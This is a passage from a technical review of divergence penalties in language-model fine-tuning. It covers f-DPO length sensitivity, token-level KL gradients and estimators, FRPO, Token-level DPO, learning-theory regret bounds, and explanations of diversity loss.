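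"A Jensen–Shannon penalty" can therefore mean either a whole-response or a token-level objective, and the closed-form policies behind f-DPO describe only the first. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about forward KL. A whole-response forward KL penalty can stay small even when a one-in-a-million response rises to 50%. Suppose that response has 20 tokens, each with a reference probability of one half, and the tuned model gives it 50% and halves the probability of every other response. Forward KL is then 0.69 nats and reverse KL is 6.2. But the sum of token-level forward KLs along the tuned model's own text is about 30 nats, because the model often generates the favoured response and gives almost no probability to the alternatives at its later tokens. If the increase is spread evenly over the 20 tokens, the sum is still about 15 nats. A token-level forward KL penalty can thus limit increases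 in the probability of rare responses much better than the whole-response version.

### Length in f-DPO

f-DPO uses the whole-response ratio, which makes it sensitive to length. A log-ratio of 0.05 per token, meaning that each token became about 5% likelier, gives u ≈ 148 over 100 tokens. Forward KL's gradient weight is 1/u, so such a winner gets a weight of about 1/148, and a loser that moved equally far in the other direction gets 148.

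The next table gives the margins for such a pair at β = 0.1.

| Tokens per response | Winner's u | Forward KL margin | DPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 148 | 14.8 | 1 |
| 500 | 72 billion | 7 billion | 5 |

At 20 tokens, the two losses treat the pair almost identically. At 100 tokens, DPO assigns the preference a probability of 73%, while forward KL assigns it nearly 100% and stops training on the pair. No single β suits a dataset that mixes short and long responses. This may be one reason Gorbatovski and colleagues needed a β of 0.005 for forward KL on worked mathematics solutions; at that value, the 100-token margin is 0.74.

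### The gradient of a token-level penalty

Reinforcement learning can avoid whole-response ratios by adding up token penalties, but the gradient then needs care. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, derive it for a general f. Let u_t be the ratio at token t. Since the text comes from π rather than π_ref, each token's contribution to the penalty is f(u_t)/u_t. The derivation then has three steps:

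1. Changing the probability of token t changes that token's own contribution, at the rate f′(u_t) − f(u_t)/u_t.
2. It also changes how often the model reaches this token and the text after it. This adds f(u_s)/u_s for token t and every later token s. Earlier contributions average out, because token t can't affect them.
3. Adding the two parts cancels f(u_t)/u_t and leaves the weight on ∇log π(y_t):

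f′(u_t) + Σ f(u_s)/u_s, summed over later tokens s > t.

Training subtracts β times this weight from the token's reward signal. The first term is the marginal penalty from f-DPO, applied to a single token. The second term penalizes the token for the divergence of the text that follows it. For reverse KL, the weight is log u_t plus the sum of all later log u_s, up to a constant. A whole-response penalty would instead give every token the same weight, f′(u), where u is the product of all the token ratios.

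Leaving the later tokens' divergence out of the gradient can change which text the model is more likely to produce. Suppose two first tokens, A and B, are equally likely under the reference policy. The model continues A exactly as the reference would, but its continuation of B has a KL divergence of 1 nat from the reference. Choosing B gives 0.05 more reward, and β is 0.1. If the continuations stay fixed, training with the full gradient settles at a 38% probability for B, because the 0.1 penalty on B's continuation exceeds the 0.05 gain in reward. Training with a gradient that includes only the first token's divergence settles at 62%.

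Tang and Munos (2025) had already published the same future sum for reverse KL in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. They tested it by training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. Gradients that included later tokens reduced the sequence-level KL faster than the best token-only version, and removing the irrelevant earlier terms sped up learning further.

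### Estimators that are right in value and wrong in gradient

Even at a single token, common code often computes the wrong gradient. Summing over a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens is expensive, so most programs estimate reverse KL from the sampled token alone. Schulman's note on approximating KL gives three estimators, written here with u for the sampled token's ratio:

- **k1** = log u
- **k2** = ½(log u)²
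- **k3** = 1/u − 1 + log u

Averaged over the model's own samples, k1 and k3 equal reverse KL exactly. k2 is slightly off.

The trouble starts when a program differentiates the estimate. The average depends on the model in two ways, through the value at each token and through how often the model samples it:

∇(average of k) = average of ∇k + average of k · ∇log π.

Automatic differentiation of the estimate gives only the first part. For k1, that part is ∇log π, which averages to zero, so the penalty adds only noise. For k2, it is log u · ∇log π, whose average is the correct gradient of reverse KL. For k3, it is (1 − 1/u)∇log π, whose average is instead the gradient of forward KL.

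The table shows the pull back toward the reference policy when there are two possible tokens and the reference gives each 50%. The pull is the derivative with respect to the log-odds.

| Tuned probabilities | k1 | k2 (correct for reverse KL) | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 90–10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 99.9–0.1 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

Near the reference policy, k2 and k3 agree, but when one token's probability has nearly vanished, k3 pulls about 70 times as hard as k2. Tang and Munos point out that this pull is accidental. The term 1/u − 1 in k3 averages to zero and is there only to reduce noise. Multiplying it by any constant leaves the estimate unbiased but multiplies the pull by that constant.

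Standard GRPO differentiates k3 in the loss, so a baseline labelled "GRPO with reverse KL" may have a token-level forward KL gradient. This is not exactly the gradient of forward KL between whole responses, because the text is sampled from the tuned model. How much the choice of gradient matters depends on how far the tuned model is from the reference policy. When Tang and Munos trained Llama 3 8B on mathematics, k3 and the correct gradient gave similar reward at a given KL. In their imitation experiment, where the two models started far apart, k3 did little to reduce reverse KL.

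Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, found a related fault and a repair. GRPO trains on text from π_old, a slightly older copy of the model, so each token's penalty should carry the weight π/π_old. GRPO leaves it out. On fresh samples the weight equals 1 and looks harmless to omit, but its gradient isn't zero. Differentiating (π/π_old) · k3 at π = π_old gives

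(k3 + 1 − 1/u)∇log π = log u · ∇log π,

which is the correct token-level gradient. The weight supplies exactly the part that automatic differentiation missed, though not the effect on later tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also derived corrected losses for both KL directions, with the current model periodically replacing the reference during training. On Qwen3-4B, their best-performing family of losses scored 59.1% on AIME 2024 and 48.3% on AIME 2025 with forward KL, and 57.1% and 50.7% with reverse KL. DAPO scored 54.4% and 44.7%. Each test has only 30 problems, so these results are not a reason to prefer either direction. The losses also clip differently from DAPO, so their lead over it may not come from the corrected penalty alone.

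### The penalty in the reward or in the loss

A program can instead subtract the estimate from the reward without differentiating it. This gives only the second part of the gradient. For k1 the first part is zero, so the result is correct, including the effect on later tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

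| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct gradient, stable | No average effect, often unstable |
| k3 | Wrong gradient, partial or complete collapse | Token-level forward KL, stable |

The collapse with k3 in the reward may have the same cause as PPO's trouble with Jensen–Shannon penalties. For a token that has become 100 times less likely, k3 is about 94, so subtracting it from the reward makes the token even less likely.

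Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, and Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. Shah and colleagues found that smaller values of β gave better scores, so the experiment is stronger evidence for computing the penalty correctly than for using a strong penalty.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses the chain rule to replace the sampled log-ratio at each position with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions. The estimate remains unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of the sampled version. In sentiment tuning, the paper's version of the gradient more often produced models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL.

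The chain rule helps less with diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses the estimators in the loss on whole sequences and reports gradient spikes with k3, eventual collapse with k1 and steady training with k2. The spikes are consistent with the length effect. If each of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of −0.05, k3 for the whole sequence is about 142, while k2 is 12.5.

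### FRPO and its results

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to put KL in the reward until software libraries adopt the weighted k3 loss. When Yao and colleagues put KL in the reward with GRPO, all three of their models collapsed.

The likely reason is GRPO's normalization. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. With right-or-wrong rewards, Yao and colleagues prove that this maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√p), where p is the success rate on a prompt, so a prompt with a success rate of 1% gets about five times the weight of one at 50%. If the reward already includes the KL penalty, the division rescales the penalty too. When every answer in the group is correct, only the KL terms differ, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels β. Even trivial differences in KL then produce a full-sized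 training signal.

This would also reconcile the collapse with Shah and colleagues' success, since their training methods subtract a baseline but don't divide by the standard deviation.

FRPO computes GRPO's normalized advantage from the checker's reward alone, then subtracts β times the sum of log u from the current token to the end of the response. It needs about ten more lines of code and no extra model. Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems, with five answers per prompt and β = 0.01. The table shows their average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy is the average over 16 attempts.

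| Model | Measure | Start | GRPO, no KL | GRPO, KL in loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | pass@16 | 36.2% | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| 1.7B | Accuracy | 15.7% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.7% |
| 4B | pass@16 | 47.5% | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| 4B | Accuracy | 21.5% | 42.5% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| 30B | pass@16 | 55.6% | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |
| 30B | Accuracy | 27.6% | 49.9% | 45.7% | 53.6% |

FRPO clearly beat the ordinary KL loss on the largest model, where it also kept entropy higher and drifted less. It did worse at 4B, and the accuracies were equal at 1.7B. If the future term were generally important, the gains would probably be more consistent across model sizes, though later tokens may matter more for models that write longer answers.

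Moving from the usual GRPO loss to FRPO adds the future term, but it also replaces a forward KL gradient with a reverse KL one, because the GRPO loss uses k3. A GRPO run with k2 in the loss would have the reverse KL gradient without the future term, and would show which change helped. Yao and colleagues list β only for FRPO, so differences in penalty strength could also affect the comparison.

Yao and colleagues compared KL directions within FRPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and reverse KL worked better. With k3, average pass@16 was 52.4% for reverse KL and 47.8% for forward KL. They suggest that forward KL probably keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. Because k3 is never negative, the sum over later tokens always acts as a penalty. They tried to correct this by subtracting a rough baseline, but that lowered reverse KL's average to 47.9%. This technical detail therefore affected the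 score about as much as the KL direction did.

Noise is another possible explanation. On the tuned model's own text, forward KL produces the same huge single-token penalties as in PPO, and FRPO adds these up over the rest of the response. The simpler estimator −log u avoids these penalties, but it is correct only on text from the reference policy. On the tuned model's text, it averages to minus the reverse KL, so it would reward drift. DPH-RL, where forward KL did better than reverse KL, avoided the problem by using stored answers from the initial model.

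### Token-level DPO

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a reverse KL penalty at every token in offline training and derives a loss that contains forward KL. Let Q(z) be the expected reward if the model writes token z next and the reference policy writes the rest.

1. At each position, the best next-token policy is proportional to π_ref(z) · exp(Q(z)/β). Solving for Q gives Q(z) = β log u(z) + β log Z.
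2. Z now depends on the text so far. As *CHiP* (2025) also explains, it doesn't cancel between a preferred and a rejected response, because the two contain different text.
3. Subtracting the average of Q under the reference policy removes Z. The average of log u under π_ref is −KL(π_ref‖π), so what remains is β log u(z) + β · KL(π_ref‖π) at that position.

Adding this up over each response gives a new margin:

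β log u_w − β log u_l + β(S_w − S_l),

where S is the sum of token-level forward KLs along a stored response. Forward KL enters as part of a baseline, not because anyone chose it as the penalty.

The resulting policy differs from DPO's optimum because Q is calculated as if the reference policy will write the rest of the response, which leaves out improvements the tuned model could make later. Suppose first token A leads to a reward of 0 or 2, depending on a second token that the reference policy picks with equal probability, while B always leads to a reward of 1. Both have Q = 1, so the token-level policy keeps them at their reference odds. If A and B have equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, DPO's optimum chooses A 99.99% of the time because it can then choose the better second token.

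The loss also rewards moving away from the reference policy along preferred responses, because this raises S_w and widens the margin. To remove this incentive, Zeng and colleagues made a second version, TDPO₂, which blocks the gradient through S_w and halves the KL term. The remaining penalty is on drift along rejected responses. It covers the full next-token distribution at each position, so it also restrains some continuations that are missing from the data, which DPO leaves unconstrained.

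They trained Pythia 2.8B on the HH dialogues and measured accuracy and entropy.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO, forward KL | 54.7% | 4.71 |
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.3% | 4.92 |

TDPO₂ did best on both measures, which would mean the accuracy–diversity trade-off in f-DPO can be avoided. But the size of the accuracy gain is doubtful, because the DPO baseline may have been weak. Wang and colleagues had reported 67.2% for ordinary DPO with the same model and dataset, almost exactly TDPO₂'s score, while the forward KL results in the two papers nearly match. The entropy gain is harder to dismiss, but a DPO run with a larger β would be needed to tell whether it comes from the token-level term or from staying closer to the reference policy. In a separate test on film reviews, both versions of TDPO achieved higher reward than DPO at a given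 KL, although larger multipliers on the KL term, up to 5, made the reward harder to improve.

Most later token-level methods change where the preference signal goes instead of the divergence. *TD-DPO* (2026) describes methods that give important tokens more weight, train on only a few selected tokens, or obtain richer feedback, for example from rewritten responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes RTO, which extracts token rewards from a DPO-trained model and then optimizes them with PPO. *CHiP* is closer to the original because it reuses the forward KL term, applying it to models that take images as well as text.

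*TokenRatio* (2026) argues that Token-level DPO still fits one comparison between two complete responses and only changes how the signal is spread over the tokens. Its own method models a preference at each token and learns it by matching probability ratios with a Bregman divergence. The training data are still comparisons of whole responses, so the token preferences come from the preference model's assumptions rather than from judgements of individual tokens.

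## Learning guarantees for a general f-divergence penalty

The closed-form policies are optimal when the reward is known. In practice, the reward has to be estimated from comparisons, and errors in the estimate make the policy worse. Learning theory studies how quickly this loss in performance shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Until recently, most results covered only reverse KL. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proved the first bounds for general f when the learner collects its own data.

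### Regret with the penalty included

In each of T rounds, the learner receives a random prompt and generates two responses, and a judge picks one according to the Bradley–Terry model. True rewards lie between 0 and 1. This setting is a *contextual bandit* because each round has only one turn. It is *online* because the judge's earlier picks influence which responses the learner generates.

Let J(π) be the average reward minus β · D_f(π, π_ref). The *suboptimality gap* of a policy π is J(π*) − J(π), where π* is the best policy, and *regret* is the sum of the gaps over all T rounds. Both include the penalty as well as the reward.

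### Why curvature makes learning faster

Without a penalty, the learner picks whichever response has the higher estimated reward. If the estimates are off by 0.1, it can pick a response that is 0.1 worse. Errors typically shrink like 1/√t after t rounds, so the total loss over T rounds grows like √T.

A curved penalty makes the objective flat near its maximum, so a small error in the estimated rewards lowers the objective by an amount roughly proportional to the error's square. Suppose two responses have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, with a reverse KL penalty at β = 0.1. If the learner misjudges the difference in rewards by 0.1, the objective falls 0.011 short of its maximum. If it misjudges the difference by 0.05, the shortfall is 0.003, about a quarter as much. When the error after t rounds shrinks as 1/√t, its square shrinks as 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds grows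 only like log T. Over a million rounds, 1/√t adds up to about 2,000 and 1/t to about 14.

Differentiating the closed-form policy gives the general rule. If e(y) is the error in the estimated reward of response y, then for small errors

gap ≈ (1/2β) · Σ w(y)(e(y) − ē)², with w(y) = π_ref(y)/f″(u(y)),

where ē is the average error weighted by w. An error matters most where f has little curvature, because the optimal ratio u is most sensitive to the reward there.

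The benefit disappears if the penalty is too weak. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied reverse KL with K possible actions and no prompts. Over T rounds, regret is at most about (K/β) · log²T when the penalty weight β is above √(K/T), and about √(KT) when β is smaller. They also proved lower bounds that match these upper bounds up to logarithmic factors. With four actions and β = 0.01, the logarithmic rate applies only after about 40,000 rounds.

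### Sampling with an exploration bonus

The first algorithm from Wu and colleagues extends a method that Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, developed for reverse KL. Each round has four steps:

1. Generate one response from the current policy and one from the previous round's policy.
2. Get the judge's label and refit the reward to all the labels so far.
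3. Add a bonus to the estimated reward of each response. The bonus is large if reward functions that agree on past comparisons could still disagree about this response.
4. Use the closed form to compute the best policy for the reward plus bonus.

The bonus makes the learner try responses that it knows little about. With high probability, it also keeps the estimated reward differences from being too low, and the proof uses this to bound each round's gap by the squared error on responses from the current policy, which are the responses that get labelled. The resulting bound is

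regret ≤ constant · (C/β) · d · log(NT/δ).

N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and C depends on f. The *eluder dimension* d measures how often the learner can still mispredict new comparisons after fitting the old ones.

Wu and colleagues describe this as O(log T) regret, but d can also grow with T. For linear rewards, d grows like log T, so the bound grows like log²T.

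The theorem requires the true reward to be among the N candidates and the reference policy to give every response positive probability. It also makes the same assumptions about f′ as the original f-DPO derivation, and these assumptions exclude total variation and plain chi-squared.

### Sampling where the policy is sensitive

The bonus can take a lot of computation, so the second algorithm omits it. It samples responses in proportion to w(y), the weight in the gap formula, so it collects the most data where reward errors add the most to the gap.

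Under reverse KL, f″(u) = 1/u, so w is the current policy. Under forward KL, w is the current policy multiplied by u, which favours responses that have already gained probability. In the usual example of three responses with reference probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but with rewards of 0, ½ and 1 and β = ½, the best forward KL policy gives the third response 48% of the time, while under the sampling rule it is sampled about 87% of the time.

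A label carries less information when one response is clearly better, so the algorithm also samples such pairs more often. In a little over half the rounds, it draws one response from a version of w tilted toward high reward and the other from a version tilted toward low reward. Together with the remaining rounds, this exactly offsets the lost information when the reward estimate is correct.

The resulting policy has a gap of order 1/T. For a reward with 25 parameters, the chance that the gap exceeds twice its typical bound is at most about 2% in the limit of large T. This guarantee is weaker than the first because it holds only as T goes to infinity and covers only the final policy, not the responses generated during learning. It also needs extra regularity conditions. The one on label variance is mild, since it always holds when true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

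### The constants for each divergence

Both bounds depend on T in the same way for every allowed f, but their constants vary with f. In the regret bound, C is the largest value of 1/(u f″(u)) over all responses and all plausible rewards. This expression is the reciprocal of the gradient weight in f-DPO, so the bound is worst for divergences that give likely winners little weight.

Wu and colleagues show that C is 1 for reverse KL and at least 1 for forward KL. They give no value for Jensen–Shannon, but the same formula applies. The next table gives the values calculated for the three responses above. The true C can be larger because it is the worst case over every candidate reward function.

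| Penalty | 1/(u f″(u)) | C in the example | C/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL plus chi-squared, β = ½ | 1/(1 + 2u) | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Jeffrey (both KL directions), β = ½ | u/(1 + u) | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Reverse KL, β = ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Forward KL, β = ½ | u | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon, β = ½ | 1 + u | 8.7 | 17 |
| Jensen–Shannon, β = 1 | 1 + u | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Rare responses make the difference much larger. Suppose a one-in-a-million response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and β = 0.1. The best forward KL policy gives the rare response 90% of the probability, so C is at least 900,000. The best Jensen–Shannon policy gives it nearly all the probability, so C is about a million. Many responses from a language model are far rarer than one in a million, so for these two penalties the bound is almost uninformative at realistic numbers of comparisons.

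Wu and colleagues conclude that the first two penalties in the table have tighter bounds than reverse KL. But these penalties are also stronger at the same β, since their curvatures at u = 1 are 3 and 2, compared with 1 for reverse KL. If their β is divided by 3 and 2 respectively to compensate, their C/β becomes larger than reverse KL's. Reverse KL then has the best constant of the five penalties.

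Whether forward KL is really this hard to learn online is an open question, and Wu and colleagues say that C may not be necessary. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) explains why C is hard to avoid. The curvature of the forward KL penalty, measured by how far the policy moves, can be as small as the reference policy's smallest probability. The paper's proof for stored data relies on underestimating rewards, so it fails when an exploration bonus makes the estimates too high.

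### Simulations

Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms on a small problem with 10 actions and a linear reward with 25 parameters, and repeated each run five times. They used the two strongest penalties from the table. They compared the algorithms with uniform sampling and with *greedy* sampling, which draws responses from the best policy for the estimated reward without a bonus.

The sensitivity-based rule did best. Greedy sampling was also competitive, which fits an earlier result by the same authors. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that greedy sampling achieves logarithmic regret under reverse KL, because the penalty already keeps the policy random enough to explore. The constant in that bound grows like e^(2/β), though, which is about 485 million at β = 0.1.

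Both stronger penalties produced smaller gaps than reverse KL. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their constants, but they report no adjustment for penalty strength, and the same reward error produces a smaller gap under a stronger penalty. They did not simulate forward KL or Jensen–Shannon. The simulated rewards, as described, would average about 3, outside the 0-to-1 range that the theorems require.

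### Learning from stored data

When all the data come from the reference policy, the learner can't collect more data on responses whose quality is uncertain. Its performance therefore depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the data represent the responses that the best policy favours. One measure of coverage is the largest value of the ratio u under the best policy.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) finds that the amount of coverage needed depends on the curvature of f. With reverse KL, the number of samples needed for a gap of ε grows as 1/(βε) times a coverage term for the best policy. The paper's lower bound shows that some such term is unavoidable. Its algorithm subtracts an uncertainty term from the estimated reward, which keeps the policy away from responses with little data.

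If f″ never falls below some positive number m, the number of samples needed grows as 1/(mβε) with no coverage term, and the learner can use the plain reward estimate. This is because the weight w(y) in the gap formula is then at most π_ref(y)/m, so the errors that matter are those on typical reference responses, which the dataset contains. Chi-squared and KL plus chi-squared meet this condition, but none of the four f-DPO penalties does, because their f″ falls to zero as u grows.

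Zhao and colleagues later showed that forward KL also achieves the 1/ε rate if the data cover the best policy, improving on the previous bound of 1/ε². Their bound depends more strongly on coverage than the one for reverse KL. With a separate reward for every prompt and response, the number of samples grows with the square of the largest ratio. The lower bound confirms the 1/ε rate but doesn't establish how much coverage is necessary.

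The last column below returns to the one-in-a-million response with a reward advantage of 1, at β = 0.1.

| Penalty | Coverage needed for the 1/ε rate | Largest ratio in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Half chi-squared, ½(u − 1)² | None beyond sampling from the reference policy | 11 |
| Reverse KL | The best policy | About 22,000 |
| Forward KL | The best policy, with a heavier dependence | 900,000 |
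| Jensen–Shannon | Not covered by either analysis | About 1 million |

The chi-squared penalty needs no coverage condition because its optimal policy can't move far from the data. For the same reason, the policy makes little use of a rare response even when that response really is better.

Experiments in the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues fit this pattern. In a linear problem with 100 actions, changing the reference policy changed the results under reverse KL, and the gap persisted as the sample grew. Under chi-squared, the results converged once the sample was large. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the reference policy affected the results under reverse KL until the sample was fairly large, while under chi-squared the effect faded with fewer samples.

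### Low regret and good answers

A policy with a small gap is nearly optimal for the penalized objective but may still often give poor answers. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 10, the best policy under reverse KL picks the better response only 52.5% of the time. A learner that always uses the reference policy has a gap of 0.0125 per round, even though it picks the worse response half the time. Ji and colleagues caution that logarithmic regret on the penalized objective may not imply optimal regret on the reward itself.

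The bounds don't measure diversity either. A policy that nearly always gives the same response has zero regret if it maximizes the penalized objective.

The theorems assume that the true reward is among the candidates, so enough data will always identify it. In practice, a reward model may be unable to represent what people want. The theorems also assume that the learner computes the best policy exactly, so the bounds don't account for noisy gradients, likelihood displacement or a model that can't represent the optimum.

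No one has yet tested the two sampling rules on a large language model. Both rules need λ, which is intractable to compute for a language model. Wu and colleagues suggest sampling token by token, but their guarantees apply only to penalties on whole responses.

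## What the methods have in common and where they differ

All these methods compare two probabilities of the same response or token. They differ in which distribution they compare the tuned model with, where the training responses come from, and whether the comparison covers a whole response or one token. The last two columns of the table give the direction of change relative to reverse KL if the experiments included it, and otherwise relative to DPO or GRPO.

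| Method | Divergence to | Data | Unit | Divergences tried | Reward or accuracy | Diversity or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-DPO | Reference | Offline | Response | Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon, alpha | Falls toward forward KL; level for Jensen–Shannon | Rises toward forward KL; level for Jensen–Shannon |
| Token-level DPO | Reference | Offline | Token | Reverse KL | Higher | Higher |
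| SquaredPO | Reference | Offline | Response | ½(log u)² | Level at first, much higher after four epochs | Not measured |
| GPO | Reference | Offline | Response | Reverse KL with six losses | Level | Not measured |
| f-PO | Target | Offline | Response | Both KLs, Jensen–Shannon, alpha | Higher | Mostly lower in a rerun |
| f-DPG | Target | Online | Response | Both KLs, Jensen–Shannon, total variation | Low for forward KL, high for Jensen–Shannon | Higher on some tasks, level on others |
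| α-DPG | Target | Online | Response | Alpha, from forward KL almost to reverse KL | Falls toward forward KL | Rises toward forward KL |
| APO | Target | Online | Response | Alpha, fixed or changing | Level | Entropy collapses near reverse KL |
| LAD | Target | Online | Response | Six, including both KLs | Higher | Higher |
| DPH-RL | Reference | Online, with stored answers for the penalty | Response | Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon, alpha | Level or higher | Mostly higher |
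| FRPO | Reference | Online | Token | Both KLs | Not compared | Lower pass@16 for forward KL |
| Wu and colleagues' sampling rules | Reference | Online | Response | KL plus chi-squared, both KLs summed | Smaller gap in simulation | Not measured |

The table names the KL directions because the alpha scale that Wang uses for APO runs opposite to α-DPG's.

Forward KL did better than reverse KL in DPH-RL, which uses stored answers from the initial model, but worse in f-DPG and FRPO, which estimate forward KL from the tuned model's own text. Noise in those estimates probably explains part of the disagreement between Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, although their models and tasks also differ. *DyJR* (2026) instead adds a Jensen–Shannon regularizer based on the model's recent successes to the GRPO loss, and omits the KL penalty toward a fixed reference.

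Jensen–Shannon has performed most consistently. It roughly matched reverse KL in f-DPO and did better in f-DPG, DPH-RL and LAD. The f-DPG and LAD comparisons better isolate the effect of the divergence because every divergence there has the same target. When the divergence penalizes departure from the reference policy, changing it also changes how strongly a given β constrains the policy.

### Equal β is not equal pressure

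Near the reference policy, a smooth penalty's strength is proportional to β · f″(1). The value of f″(1) is 1 for either KL direction and ½ for f-DPO's Jensen–Shannon generator. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* and the DPH-RL paper use half that generator, so their f″(1) is ¼. Even so, the β values in DPH-RL made its Jensen–Shannon penalty about five times as strong as its forward KL penalty near the reference policy.

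In the three-response example, with reference probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and rewards 0, 1 and 2, the policy trained with the Jensen–Shannon penalty gives the best response a probability of about 77% at β = 1 and about 45% at β = 2. Comparing penalties only at β = 1 would therefore make Jensen–Shannon look very bad for diversity. The next table instead compares them with β chosen separately for each penalty to give an average reward of 1.2.

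| Penalty | Entropy at β = 1 | β for an average reward of 1.2 | Policy at that reward | Entropy at that reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1.09 | 0.82 | (0.22, 0.37, 0.42) | 1.06 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.93 | (0.25, 0.30, 0.45) | 1.07 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.68 | 1.97 | (0.25, 0.29, 0.45) | 1.07 |
| Forward KL | 1.05 | 1.01 | (0.27, 0.25, 0.47) | 1.06 |

At β = 1, the entropies for reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon differ by 0.41 nats. At equal reward, the entropies of all four policies are within about 0.01 nats of each other, but forward KL still leaves more probability on the worst response and less on the middle one than the others do.

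No single conversion factor for β works everywhere, because the tails of the penalties differ more than their curvatures. Jensen–Shannon at β = 2 has the same curvature as forward or reverse KL at β = 1, but the three penalties give very different policies when the third reward rises to 10. In real training experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best β for forward KL was 10 to 20 times smaller than the best β for DPO.

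A fair comparison would use the same starting model, data, source of samples and unit (response or token) for every divergence. It would tune β and the learning rate separately for each one, with the same number of runs, and compare diversity at equal accuracy. Matching runs on KL(π‖π_ref) would favor the reverse KL penalty, because the best policy under that penalty has the highest possible reward at its KL distance. Another penalty could do better on that measure only if training fell short of the optimum.

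The measure of diversity also shouldn't rise just because accuracy does. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. Suppose one model is right 10% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions. Another is always right but gives one of the two solutions 90% of the time. In eight attempts, the first finds 0.67 distinct solutions on average and the second 1.57, so counting solutions makes the second look more varied. But two correct answers differ 50% of the time for the first model and 18% of the time for the second.

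### Rival explanations of lost diversity

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) argues that reverse KL's mode-seeking behavior is the root cause of collapse. Its method, DMPO, gives each sampled answer a target share based on the answer's reward and adds a loss that pulls the model toward those shares. DMPO scored 43.9% for solution quality on hard optimization problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. If the paper's explanation of collapse is right, switching to forward KL alone should help.

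DMPO is not a direct test of that. For stability, it minimizes the squared error between the two sets of shares instead of forward KL. Squared error is usually justified as an approximation to KL when the two sets nearly match, and that justification applies equally to both KL directions. DMPO's target also gives equally good answers equal shares, which nothing in GRPO's objective encourages, so the gain could come from the target.

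**Maximizing expected reward.** Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the objective itself. For a simple model that chooses directly among outcomes, they show that gradient ascent changes the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage. If two correct answers have the same positive advantage, this is the feedback that Lochab and colleagues found in GRPO, in which the more common answer pulls further ahead.

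Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable is too strong for right-or-wrong rewards, because a correct answer's advantage is then the model's current error rate. The pressure toward collapse therefore fades as accuracy improves and stops if the model is always right. The formula also leaves out any penalty for departing from the reference policy. Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure and needs careful tuning. On this view, another divergence might resist collapse better or worse, but it wouldn't remove the cause.

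The remedy divides each outcome's reward by its frequency in the group of samples. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region, while the modified version covered all four. For long answers, the method requires a rule for when two answers count as the same outcome. If every answer in a group counts as different, all the rewards grow by the same factor, and GRPO's normalization cancels that factor.

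Lochab and colleagues blame the combination of that feedback and a reward that is the same for every correct answer. Their method, UCPO, adds a term that favours equal probabilities for all correct answers. It raised pass@64 on AIME 2024 by up to 10 percentage points.

This explanation predicts that having a penalty matters more than the choice of penalty. All four f-DPO penalties favour the reference policy's split among correct answers. None favours an even split, so a developer who wants one has to change the target or the reward. Lochab and colleagues used no reference penalty in their experiments, so they didn't test these predictions.

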